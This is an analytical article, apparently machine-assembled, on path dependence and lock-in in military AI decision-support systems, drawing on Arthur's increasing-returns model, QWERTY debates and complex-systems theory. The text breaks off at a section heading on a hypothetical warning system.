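# Path dependence and lock-in in military AI decision-support systems

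## Military decision-support systems and the meaning of lock-in

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that processes data to inform or recommend a decision that a human formally takes. Armed forces use such systems to sift intelligence, propose targets and compare plans. Many newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* overview, several countries now use AI-based DSS in military operations.

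Early choices about a military decision-support system can be hard to reverse, including which images developers train it on, which company hosts it and how its output appears on a commander's screen. Social scientists analyse this problem as path dependence, a process in which early events, even small ones, shape which outcomes remain possible later. Lock-in is the state in which leaving a path is so expensive or disruptive that an organisation stays on it even if it knows of a better one. An army in this state may keep using a poor targeting tool and striking the wrong people as a result.

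### From sensor data to a commander's decision

Satellites, drones and radars collect far more material than analysts can read, and a DSS exists largely to close that gap. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe the process using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision making. In the observe and orient phases, a DSS parses raw data and assembles a picture of the situation. For the decide phase, it can generate and rank possible courses of action.

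One commercial example is MetaConstellation, a platform from Palantir, the American data company that also builds the Maven Smart System for US forces. It takes in satellite images, radar and acoustic data, ships' identification signals and social-media posts. Image-recognition models find and track objects, while language models search the text for signs of hostile actors and their plans. Users can ask the system questions in plain English and set rules that trigger alerts. Much of this description rests on Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat such claims without scrutiny.

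Suppose an army uses software to find mobile missile launchers. Each day the software cuts new satellite and drone imagery into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which show a launcher. A trained model scores every tile from 0 to 1, and the software sends each tile that scores above a chosen threshold to an analyst. At the current threshold, the software flags 90 per cent of the tiles that show a launcher and 1 per cent of those that do not. The analyst therefore receives 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,980), and nobody looks at the two tiles with launchers that the software missed. The analyst confirms or rejects each flag. Confirmed launchers appear on the commander's map, and the commander decides what to do about them. The software also stores the analyst's verdicts, which developers use to train the next version.

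The figures are illustrative, but the arrangement is plausible. The commander has full formal authority, yet chooses among points on a map, and which points appear depends on a threshold that someone else set, perhaps years earlier.

### Rules written by hand and models trained on data

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, chains of if-then questions to which their builders gradually added specialist knowledge. A system for finding launchers, for example, might have a rule to report any vehicle near a paved road that exceeds a certain length and has a certain number of axles. With machine learning, instead of writing rules, developers give the model a large set of labelled images, and training adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels.

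The US Government Accountability Office divides the history of AI into three waves: expert systems that reason from hand-coded logic, statistical learning, and systems meant to adapt to context. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses this division to explain why newer systems are harder to fit into a military organisation. Hard-coded logic was often easy to explain. Statistical systems did narrow jobs that needed little grasp of context, such as translating documents or identifying targets. Current attempts to build systems that advise on strategy require both the people who build the software and those who install it to know many fields.

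Lock-in depends most on where an error is located and who can reach it. An engineer can rewrite a bad rule in a decision tree, but a bad tendency in a trained model has no single location because it is spread across parameters learned from data. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis make the related point that reviewers cannot audit specific points on the path to a decision where machine learning is used.

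However, Wood and colleagues note that developers can potentially retrain AI-based systems as conditions change, which should make them more adaptable than a complicated set of old rules. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the error and having data that would correct it. If the launcher tool misses vehicles under camouflage netting, retraining it on the launchers it has already found will not help much.

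### Intelligence, targeting and the resort to force

In intelligence analysis, the output is a claim about the world, such as that an object is a launcher or that a face belongs to a particular officer. Some tools are narrow, such as the facial-recognition system from Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine. The company claims to have 10 billion facial images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues call the system's overall reliability unclear. Given time, an analyst can at least check this kind of output against another source.

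Targeting and planning systems go further and propose an action. The best-known are those Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets. Commanders also want help at the operational level of war, between the single battle and national strategy, where they must combine a great deal of information quickly. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cautions that predicting what people will do differs from making predictions based on physical laws. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but there is no accurate model of what an enemy commander will do next, and data on combat are scarce and often skewed by deception.

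The resort to force is a state's decision whether to begin using armed force, as distinct from decisions made during the fighting. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could affect this decision. In automated self-defence, a machine could start the fighting itself, for example by responding to a cyber attack. With a DSS, human leaders still make the final decision, and the definition used here covers only this case. So far AI has influenced the decision mostly indirectly, through intelligence work, although the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks. Erskine and Miller call more direct use "imminent and inevitable", though the reported tests suggest only that it is likely.

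These uses differ in how much an organisation can learn from its mistakes. An army at war makes many targeting decisions and can inspect at least some of the results. Müller and colleagues point out that a decision to go to war happens once per war and typically concerns a new enemy, and that nobody can observe what would have followed from the opposite choice. They contrast this with cryptography, where failure is clearly defined as the enemy reading the message and acting on it. A flaw in a system that advises on whether to go to war could therefore survive undetected for decades.

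The uses also overlap in practice. If the launcher tool reports 40 launchers near a border where there were 20 last week, that count is an intelligence finding. The same count may be used to draw up a target list, and it may reach a cabinet that is debating whether an attack is imminent. An error in the image model would then reach people who have not seen the images.

### Path dependence, inertia and commitment

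Writers on military technology often use "path dependence" loosely. A post by the U.S. Naval Academy on AI adoption defines it as past decisions and successes constraining present behaviour and future choices. That definition covers almost everything an armed force does, because past decisions constrain every armed force.

The term *path dependence* is more useful with an explanation of why a path becomes harder to leave. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI teaching, draws on the political scientist Paul Pierson's argument that leaving a path gets harder the longer an organisation follows it. It also draws on the economist Brian Arthur's idea that inferior practices persist because switching costs (the money, time, risk and lost capability involved in changing to another system) are high. The paper uses these ideas to explain outdated syllabuses, but it also attributes the syllabuses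 to "institutional inertia", as if the terms were interchangeable. It is useful to distinguish the terms because each calls for a different response.

A headquarters that keeps a clumsy report format because nobody has bothered to replace it is showing inertia. One order would end the practice within a week, and the change would be about as easy in the tenth year as in the first. An order alone is not enough to replace a targeting system if the headquarters has built its data files, training courses and links with allied units around it. Staff would have to retrain, engineers would have to convert the files, and the headquarters would have reduced capability during the changeover. The headquarters is locked in if these difficulties are great enough to keep it using a system that it knows to be worse.

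A deliberate long-term commitment can look identical to lock-in from outside. A state may compare the alternatives, sign a twenty-year agreement to operate a shared air-defence network with an ally, and make withdrawal expensive on purpose so that the ally can rely on the commitment. This becomes lock-in only if the reasons for the commitment lapse, a better arrangement is available, and the cost of exit still keeps the state from leaving.

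Long use of a system is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. An army may use the same software for fifteen years out of habit, by design, because it cannot afford to switch, or because nothing better exists. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which alternatives the army was aware of and how much switching would have cost at different dates. Path dependence can also occur without lock-in. For example, an early choice of training images may shape every later version of the launcher tool and still be easy to undo.

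### Developers, integrators and users

Where such costs build up depends on people as much as on code. The idea of a sociotechnical system, which treats people, organisation and technology as one whole, comes from research on British coal mining that Eric Trist began in the 1950s. Müller and colleagues apply it to military AI and distinguish three groups: developers, who create the system; integrators, who work between developers and users to fit it into existing military and governmental structures; and users, who may be analysts, officers, legal advisers or political leaders.

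In the launcher example, developers choose the training images and decide what counts as a launcher. Integrators connect the model's flags to the commander's map, set the threshold and explain what a score of 0.8 means. The analyst and the commander are the users. One person may belong to more than one group, and people with the same job title, such as lawyer or interface designer, may work in all three.

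Integrators get the least attention, since people notice them mainly when they are missing. Müller and colleagues cite the Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen and which accidentally included a journalist. The messaging app's encryption worked, but a phone had automatically saved a wrong number, an error that a trained integrator would probably have anticipated. Integrators can also lack the authority to insist on safeguards. A minister or general who dislikes a safeguard may overrule the person who installed it, and an outside consultant who objects may lose the job.

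The worry about path dependence in this field owes much to an earlier article by Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht, *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency in AI resort-to-force decision making* (2024). They argue that many AI developers have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of what they build, and that if they develop systems without ethical reflection, "minor flaws can spiral into harmful machine-made decisions". They maintain that harmful path dependencies can only be avoided by training developers in the ethical and developmental issues that arise over a system's life, and propose ten "pillars" of responsible development for this purpose.

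The claim that a minor flaw can spiral does not establish how often this happens. In a DSS, a person makes the decision, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why analysts and commanders would fail to stop the flaw from affecting it. A minor flaw may also stay minor. A launcher-detection tool that misplaces every vehicle by two metres will do no harm for years if the army only needs a count. For the flaw to spiral, something has to increase its effects, such as a new use for which two metres matter, or a later model that developers train on the faulty output.

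Civilian experience offers a possible comparison. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,524 reports of workplace AI incidents across 171 occupational tasks and 12 sectors. A collection of that size can help trace how harm came about, but not how many small errors never hurt anyone, because those produce no incident report.

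The word "only" in the 2024 argument is also hard to defend. In a later article, the same researchers consider a government that adopts an off-the-shelf large language model, a system that generates text, to advise on the use of force. The government cannot ask the developers to rebuild the core model, and their training may have had nothing to do with war. Any protection must then come largely from integrators and users.

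### What can be locked in

In the narrowest kind of lock-in, a model's behaviour persists. Integrators can adjust an off-the-shelf model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Müller and colleagues warn that biases in the core model, such as a tendency to recommend escalation, are hard to remove this way and will need substantial human oversight.

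An organisation's way of working can persist after the software has gone. Erskine and Davis expect that a state which relies on AI-based DSS in decisions about war would disrupt its own chains of command, obscure steps in its decision making and build deference to computer outputs into its procedures. They also expect its future plans to be "overdetermined by past plans and actions". This is a prediction rather than a finding from a ministry that has gone through it. For example, if the army with the launcher tool disbanded the team that used to search imagery by eye, a better model would not bring back that team or its skills.

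A state can also become dependent on a supplier. A publication from Harvard's Belfer Center describes governments across the world as increasingly reliant on private companies for the infrastructure and expertise to modernise their militaries. These arrangements often involve several firms. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services partnered to supply US defence and intelligence agencies with Anthropic's Claude models, Palantir's data platform and Amazon's computing. In a brief for Erskine's report, Miah Hammond-Errey recommends that Australia map such dependencies and fund forecasts of future ones, which suggests that she does not think the government has an adequate picture of them now.

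The supplier can also change terms that its customers may have taken as fixed. Erskine and Miller record that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes widened what armed forces could buy, but the companies could also tighten their rules again.

A state can escape one of these conditions and remain in another. If it replaces a faulty launcher model with a better one from the same company, it fixes the behaviour but still depends on that company. If it changes companies, its analysts may keep approving flags exactly as before. A supplier's routine update to a core model can also change the model's behaviour overnight without making the state any freer to leave. Müller and colleagues warn that such an update may wreck the integration work built around the model.

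## How increasing returns turn an early lead into lock-in

Economists explain much lock-in by increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive the more people use it. Engineers fix faults as users find them, staff learn a tool's quirks, and a standard gains value as more people share it. The encyclopedia entry *Path dependence* points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the connecting lines use it.

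Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of this process. His 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how an accidental early lead can decide which of two technologies everybody ends up using. Economists resisted the idea. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the paper, it took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal, where it appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. That article has since been cited over 13,000 times, according to Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

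### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each must choose on arrival because its old equipment has just worn out, and it then keeps what it chose. Half the adopters are type R and naturally prefer A, the other half are type S and prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices to attract customers.

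An adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects its own preference, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters. If n<sub>A</sub> adopters have already chosen A and n<sub>B</sub> have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a<sub>R</sub> + r × n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r × n<sub>B</sub> |
| Type S | a<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>B</sub> |

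Here a<sub>R</sub> is larger than b<sub>R</sub>, and b<sub>S</sub> is larger than a<sub>S</sub>. The amounts that each earlier adoption adds are r and s, which are both positive under increasing returns.

Each adopter takes the higher payoff, so a type S adopter abandons its natural preference when a<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>A</sub> exceeds b<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>B</sub>. This happens when A's lead, n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>, exceeds (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>) / s. Similarly, a type R adopter switches to B when B's lead exceeds (a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>) / r. Whether either type switches depends only on the lead, regardless of the total number of adoptions.

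While the lead stays between these two thresholds, each type follows its own preference, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. This is a random walk. Once the lead crosses a threshold, both types choose the leader and the lead can only grow. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the same thresholds and describes each as an absorbing barrier, meaning that the lead cannot cross back.

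Suppose image-analysis teams across a military alliance choose between two tools for finding missile launchers. Teams that watch deserts prefer tool A, and teams that watch forests prefer tool B. Each team values its preferred tool at 10 and the other at 8. Each earlier adoption of a tool adds 0.1 to its value, because more users bring more shared training data and more experienced staff.

A forest team prefers tool B by 2 points, so it chooses A only when A's lead, multiplied by 0.1, exceeds 2, which requires a lead of more than 20. At exactly 20 the team is indifferent, and if indifferent teams stick with their own preference, a lead of 21 locks in A. If the tools start level, it takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions for either to get that far ahead, a standard result for random walks. (If indifferent teams toss a coin, the average falls to about 414.) Half of all runs lock in within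 about 335 adoptions, but roughly 8 per cent take more than 1,000.

A lead improves a tool's chances long before it reaches 21 teams. If A is ahead by x teams, its chance of winning is (21 + x) / 42. A tool that gets seven teams ahead, perhaps because its salesman visited first, has a two-in-three chance of being adopted everywhere. With a lead of 14, the chance is five in six.

### Four properties of the outcome

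The first of Arthur's four conclusions about choice under increasing returns is that the outcome is unpredictable. An observer who knows every team's preferences and payoffs can predict that one tool will take over, and can give the odds, but can't predict which tool it will be. That depends on what Arthur calls historical small events, which are too fine for the observer to see. In this example, they are the dates when each team's old equipment wears out.

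The process is also non-ergodic, meaning that different sequences of small events can lead to different long-run results. With increasing returns, the alliance can end up using only A or only B, depending on the order in which the same teams arrive. If earlier adoptions added nothing to a tool's value, desert teams would always choose A and forest teams B, and each tool's share would approach one half regardless of arrival order. Diminishing returns give the same result, because a tool that gets too far ahead becomes less attractive.

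Arthur uses "inflexible" to mean that a small change in payoffs cannot alter later choices once one technology has won. When A's lead reaches 21, forest teams prefer it by only 0.1, so a subsidy slightly larger than that would persuade the next forest team to choose B. Each further adoption of A widens the gap by 0.1. After 100 more adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, which is more than either tool was worth to anyone at the start.

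Finally, the outcome may be inefficient. In the launcher example, the two tools mirror each other, so neither is the wrong winner. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) examines an example of Arthur's in which the wrong technology does win. The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B improves faster and would overtake A after thirty adoptions. The first adopter therefore chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next adopter, and B never gets started. Individually rational choices thus leave a large group with the worse technology.

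Lock-in does not require accidents. Arthur considers the most common real case to be one in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then the conditions change. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. A targeting tool built for a desert war and still in use when the fighting moves to a city would fit this pattern better than the random-walk model.

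### When increasing returns do not lead to lock-in

The model's result holds only if returns keep rising. If users eventually learn all there is to learn about both tools, further adoption no longer improves either one, and the two can coexist. Different needs can also keep a market divided. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s because the ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different kinds of raw cotton. A navy and an army that work with very different sensor data might likewise keep separate tools for decades.

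The number of adopters also matters, and armed forces have far fewer than consumer markets. If the alliance in the example has only 50 teams, the chance that either tool gets 21 ahead is about 1 in 200. Lock-in would need much stronger feedback to happen in this way. If each adoption added 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of five would be enough, and reaching it would take 25 adoptions on average. Feedback that strong is plausible where teams must exchange files every day, but an analyst would have to measure it.

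A defence ministry can also bypass the process by ordering every team to use A. Arthur's odds do not apply to such an order, but increasing returns may still explain why it becomes hard to reverse.

Accounts of lock-in can overstate the danger if they include only the feedback that strengthens a trend. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this objection to scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people, arguing that they omit the feedback that would slow the process. Military systems also face corrective pressure. Enemies learn to hide from a tool that works, auditors examine its cost, and rival services compete for its funding. The same caution applies to later versions of Arthur's model, including one adapted to delegating decisions to AI.

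### Political institutions and organisations

Armies work through orders, budgets and law rather than the independent choices of Arthur's adopters. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that increasing returns are especially strong under such conditions. Political action usually requires many people to act together, so each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Formal rules bind even those who would rather leave. People who gain authority early can use it to change the rules in their favour, which extends their advantage. Because political goals are many and decisions are only loosely linked to their results, people can misread failure for years.

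Pierson adds that the forces that correct mistakes in markets are weaker in politics. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but citizens usually cannot switch to another ministry. Officials often leave office before a reform shows results, so they have little reason to pursue it. The people who design institutions may also deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors.

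Defence fits most of this description. The general who introduces a decision-support system will probably have moved to another post before its weaknesses show, while a successor who replaces the system will have to deal with the disruption immediately. War is the exception, because an enemy is a competitor and a defeat can expose a bad system quickly. There is no such test in peacetime, and exercises are a weak substitute if the same organisation designs them and assesses the results.

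In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economist Paul David (1994) applies path dependence to organisations, comparing their information channels and codes to long-lived machinery. People must learn a code before they can work together, and what they have learned is of little use elsewhere. If every officer in a headquarters reads a red triangle as "confirmed launcher" and an amber one as "probable", that shared understanding is an investment, though it appears in no budget. The headquarters would lose that investment if it adopted a new system with different symbols.

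*Organizational Path Dependence* (Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch, 2009) describes how an organisation gets into this position in three phases. In the preformation phase, it has a wide range of options, although its history makes some more likely than others. The formation phase begins at a critical juncture, when a decision or event sets off a self-reinforcing process, though people may recognise this only in hindsight. One pattern becomes dominant and the alternatives become steadily harder to choose. In the lock-in phase, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern and can no longer adopt a better one, though some variation within it remains possible.

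For the army with the launcher tool, preformation might be a year of trials with four products. The critical juncture could be a decision to send one of them to a brigade that is about to deploy, because it is the only one ready. During formation, each of the mechanisms that Sydow and his co-authors identify would reinforce that choice. Other brigades adopt the tool to work with the first (coordination). The army buys a mapping system that works best with it (complementarity). Analysts become faster with practice (learning), and ambitious officers train on it because they expect it to become the standard (adaptive expectations). By the time of lock-in, the army can still adjust thresholds and menus, but it no longer seriously considers proposals to change the tool.

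This account is a conceptual framework and does not show how often organisations complete all three phases. It is useful in practice because it distinguishes formation from lock-in. For an army in the formation phase, changing course is still manageable, even if everyone involved already talks as though the choice were final.

### The US Navy and the civilian reactor

In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, Robin Cowan (1990) traced how a military choice shaped a civilian industry. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, engineers were considering several kinds of reactor. These differed mainly in the coolant, which carries heat away from the core, and the moderator, which slows the neutrons. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada developed a heavy-water design, and Britain and France worked on gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators.

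The US Navy wanted a power plant for submarines, and Hyman Rickover's naval reactor programme concentrated on light water. Light-water reactors are compact, which matters much more in a submarine than in a power station. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, drew on the naval work and began operating in 1957. By the time a commercial market developed, light water had years of engineering experience and government money behind it. Cowan argues that rival designs arrived too late to overcome this head start, and that light water came to dominate the world market even though many considered it inferior.

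The case differs from Arthur's model at the start, because the Navy's choice was neither small nor random. It fits the later stage, in which experience with one design makes it the safest purchase for the next customer. The customers who inherited the design also had different needs from the Navy. Something similar could happen if an intelligence agency paid to develop an image model for counting vehicles and an army later adopted it for choosing targets.

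Cowan has stronger evidence for how light water reactors came to dominate than for whether their dominance left the world worse off. Nobody built and refined the alternatives on the same scale, so any estimate of how good they would have become is partly guesswork. The same problem affects broader claims, such as the argument in Mabrok's *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) that Cold War spending entrenched chemical rockets and marginalised other forms of propulsion for decades. Mabrok relies on historical analogy and does not measure what better-funded alternatives would have achieved.

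### Collingridge's dilemma

If a choice is easiest to change early, it makes sense to act then. Arthur advises a government that clearly favours one outcome to tilt the process towards it at the outset. But he recognises that the eventual returns to a young technology may be hard to estimate, and that exploring many unknown paths costs money.

David Collingridge made this problem the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The dilemma has two causes, early ignorance and later entrenchment, and a remedy for one, such as better testing to reduce ignorance, may do nothing about the other. Collingridge put more weight on keeping decisions easy to correct than on reducing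 ignorance, because he doubted that anyone could forecast the effects well enough.

In military software the two stages may overlap. A ministry testing the launcher tool in peacetime cannot know how it will perform against an enemy who has learned to fool it. The ministry may find out only in the first weeks of a war, after its staff have come to depend on the tool. Despite this dilemma, some early mistakes are avoidable. If developers trained the tool entirely on summer images, the ministry could have found out before purchase, by asking, that nobody had tested it on snow.

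### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Researchers have long argued over whether the typewriter shows that markets lock people into bad choices. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors soon offered designs that did not jam and had more sensible keyboards. By the mid-1890s, however, the industry was settling on QWERTY.

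David attributes this to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then acted together. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout (technical interrelatedness). Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY training more worthwhile (economies of scale). Typists also could not easily unlearn a layout (quasi-irreversibility of investment). David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back with another of the same colour, which researchers also use to model data collection.

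Changing keyboards was cheap for manufacturers and getting cheaper, while the cost of retraining the growing number of typists kept rising, so firms adapted the machines to people's habits. A software company that wants to displace an established military system may do the same by copying its screens and scoring scale. Any bad habit those screens encourage would then remain after the original product was replaced.

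David's stronger claim is that the industry settled on the "wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak apparently had some part in overseeing the Navy study. A later test for the US General Services Administration found QWERTY at least as efficient, and research from the 1950s to the 1970s showed little or no advantage for Dvorak. David's account of how the standard spread may still be right, but the keyboard is poor evidence that the industry settled on an inferior system.

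Video recorders are another disputed example. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists VHS among the inferior technologies that locked in a market. Liebowitz and Margolis argue instead that Betamax had the early lead and lost it because customers preferred the longer recording time of VHS. In their account, Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders, which took a larger cassette, arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time, twice that of Betamax, and outsold it within months.

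### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers on path dependence use evidence for modest claims to support a much more ambitious one. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects and is hard to reverse, but the path may be as good as any other. In the second, people later discover that another path would have been better, but nobody could have known this when they chose. In the third, people took or kept the worse path even though a better one was achievable and someone knew of it or could have found out.

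On this view, only third-degree path dependence counts as a failure, because it is the only kind in which someone could have done better. The test includes every cost of switching, including the cost of getting many people to switch at once. If the total is more than the better system is worth, keeping the existing system is the efficient choice.

They also doubt that Arthur's numerical example would play out as he suggests. If adopters know the payoffs, and know that many others will follow and make B worth more to all of them, they can all choose B from the start. If each adopter's payoff depends only on those who came before, everyone would rather wait than go first, and something outside the payoff table must start the process. They suggest that ownership could do this. With 100 adopters expected, the sole owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early adopters and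 the sole owner of B up to 2,090, so the owner of the better technology can outbid the owner of the worse one.

Arthur's model rules out both responses by assumption, since his adopters cannot wait and nobody owns the technologies. The disagreement is largely about which assumptions fit a given case. Arthur asserts in the abstract of his 1989 article that rational expectations about what others will adopt can make lock-in worse. Foresight helps when people know which technology will become better, but if they know only which one is likely to win, they adopt the leader sooner.

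Military software does not fully fit either side's assumptions. Companies own their platforms and can offer cheap trials to win early users. But the supplier able to spend the most is the one that expects to earn the most from the army later, and it will be the best supplier only if more useful products earn more profit. Secrecy also prevents buyers from comparing results. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative verdict on the evidence to private markets and acknowledge that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

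An army should not ignore second-degree path dependence either, because a commander whose tool cannot recognise a new type of launcher has a problem whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count unforeseeable errors as failures because they are asking whether markets fail. Whether an error was foreseeable still matters for blame and for the choice of remedy. Avoidable errors call for better decisions at the time of purchase or review, while unforeseeable ones call for systems that are easy to change.

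### Evidence of avoidable lock-in in a military system

To show third-degree path dependence in the army that uses the launcher tool, an inquiry would first need to compare the tool fairly with a specific alternative. Both tools would have to process the same images, taken in realistic conditions, and someone would have to establish by other means where the launchers were. The sample would have to include tiles that the current tool did not flag, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the launchers it misses. A supplier's demonstration on images it chose itself would not be enough.

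The inquiry would also need to establish when the army knew, or could have known, about the better tool. A test report, a complaint from analysts or a warning from an ally could show that it knew when it signed or renewed the contract. If the better tool appeared three years after the original purchase, that purchase was at worst an unforeseeable mistake, though a later renewal might not be. Not knowing is a weak defence if a short trial would have revealed the difference, because Liebowitz and Margolis count information that somebody could have obtained.

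Switching tools also reduces performance for a time. Suppose that the current tool finds 18 of the 20 launchers in each day's imagery and the alternative finds 19. During an eight-week changeover, while analysts retrain, the army would find only 12 a day. It would lose 6 × 56 = 336 detections and then gain one a day, so it would need 336 days after the changeover to make up the loss. An army that expects five quiet years should switch if the price is reasonable. An army that expects the war to be decided within six months should keep its current tool, and doing so would not be evidence of failure.

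An army that makes a costly and avoidable mistake by keeping a decision-support tool may have done so out of inertia or to favour a domestic company, rather than because of increasing returns. Evidence of increasing returns would include switching costs that are estimated to rise as more units adopt the tool, or new units that prefer the alternative but choose the current tool because neighbouring units use it. If units without such ties also choose the tool after a fair trial, the simplest explanation is that it is good.

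The hardest part is deciding whose losses to count. The definition Liebowitz and Margolis use refers to the total benefit to society, not just to the ministry that pays for the software. A false alarm may take up two minutes of an analyst's time, or it may lead to a strike on a farmer's lorry. The calculation above includes only launchers found. A tool that found no more launchers but produced far fewer false alarms could still be worth eight weeks of disruption. An inquiry that relied on the ministry's accounts would probably not show this.

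## Military decision-making as a complex system

In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and influences later adopters only by adding to a technology's lead. The people and software in a headquarters influence one another in many more ways, and the enemy responds to all of them. Complex-systems theory studies this kind of mutual influence. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) draws partly on Arthur's later work on the economy to define a complex system as one with many parts that interact with and adapt to one another.

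*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper on AI regulation, distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. A jet engine has many parts, but it is complicated rather than complex because engineers can largely predict its behaviour by studying those parts. This method doesn't work for a complex system, whose behaviour depends on how the parts respond to one another.

Suppose the launcher tool reports a few too many launchers near a border, and the army sends patrols to look. The enemy sees the patrols and moves its launchers out of their depots so that a single strike cannot destroy them all. The tool now finds many more launchers in the open, and the army sends more patrols. A small miscount has led to a disproportionately large crisis. The crisis is emergent behaviour, which comes from the interaction of the parts and which no part shows alone. It also depends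 on adaptation, because the enemy changed its plans in response to the patrols.

Large effects are possible in a complex system, but not inevitable. If the enemy had hidden its launchers under netting instead, the count would have fallen and the alarm would have ended.

### Organisations that combine people and AI

In *A complex-systems view of military decision making* (2024), Osonde Osoba treats military decision-making systems as complex adaptive systems, whose parts change their behaviour as conditions change. In *Responsible AI governance for military decision-making* (2025), Osoba expects that competition between states and growing security needs will push armed forces towards AI, which will make their decision-making more complex. There are few clear precedents for governing this shift. The article also considers what armed forces might gain from AI, which much of the writing on the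 subject neglects.

Osoba proposes a minimal standard for AI governance, adapted from practice in private companies. Osoba hopes it would build a culture of accountability, in which people combine technical knowledge with the judgment they need when governance concepts are in dispute. Erskine and Miller add that such control would help a state show other countries that it follows international norms. However, the standard's effect on culture is argued rather than demonstrated, and a ministry could complete the paperwork without changing its culture.

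Osoba and Williams agree on much, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Australian National University lists both as contributors to the policy report from the same research project, which Toni Erskine led from 2022 to 2025.

### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams divide the complexity that AI adds into three kinds. One kind, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the links between components, both inside the system (such as code and sensors) and outside it (such as networks and user inputs). A fault in one component can spread to others and may have effects far from where it began. The number of possible links grows faster than the number of components, so doubling the components from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

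Erskine and Miller think the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community will probably develop separate AI systems, so a president could receive conflicting assessments in a crisis. This might be useful, since it would warn the president that at least one assessment is wrong. If the systems had all learned from the same data, their agreement could be more misleading than a conflict.

Software complexity comes from models that learn and whose outputs are probabilistic. People can no longer tell how the software reached a result. They may then trust it too much and stop questioning it, or trust it too little and ignore a valid warning. Assaad and Williams argue that the unpredictability has limits, because a system cannot go beyond its functions and capabilities. For example, software that only writes threat analyses cannot fire a missile. But this limit offers little reassurance when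 the software advises a leader on going to war, because a mistaken recommendation to attack is within its functions.

Dynamic complexity comes from the speed and scale at which AI develops and spreads. Safety rules fall behind, and people reuse data for purposes other than the one they collected it for. Data also arrive with different delays, so a recommendation may combine a satellite image from an hour ago, an intercepted message from yesterday and a press report from last week, and portray a situation that never existed at any one moment.

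The categories overlap. For example, a late data feed is a problem of both timing and interaction. A reviewer can use the categories to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much risk each one adds.

### An error in a hypothetical warning system

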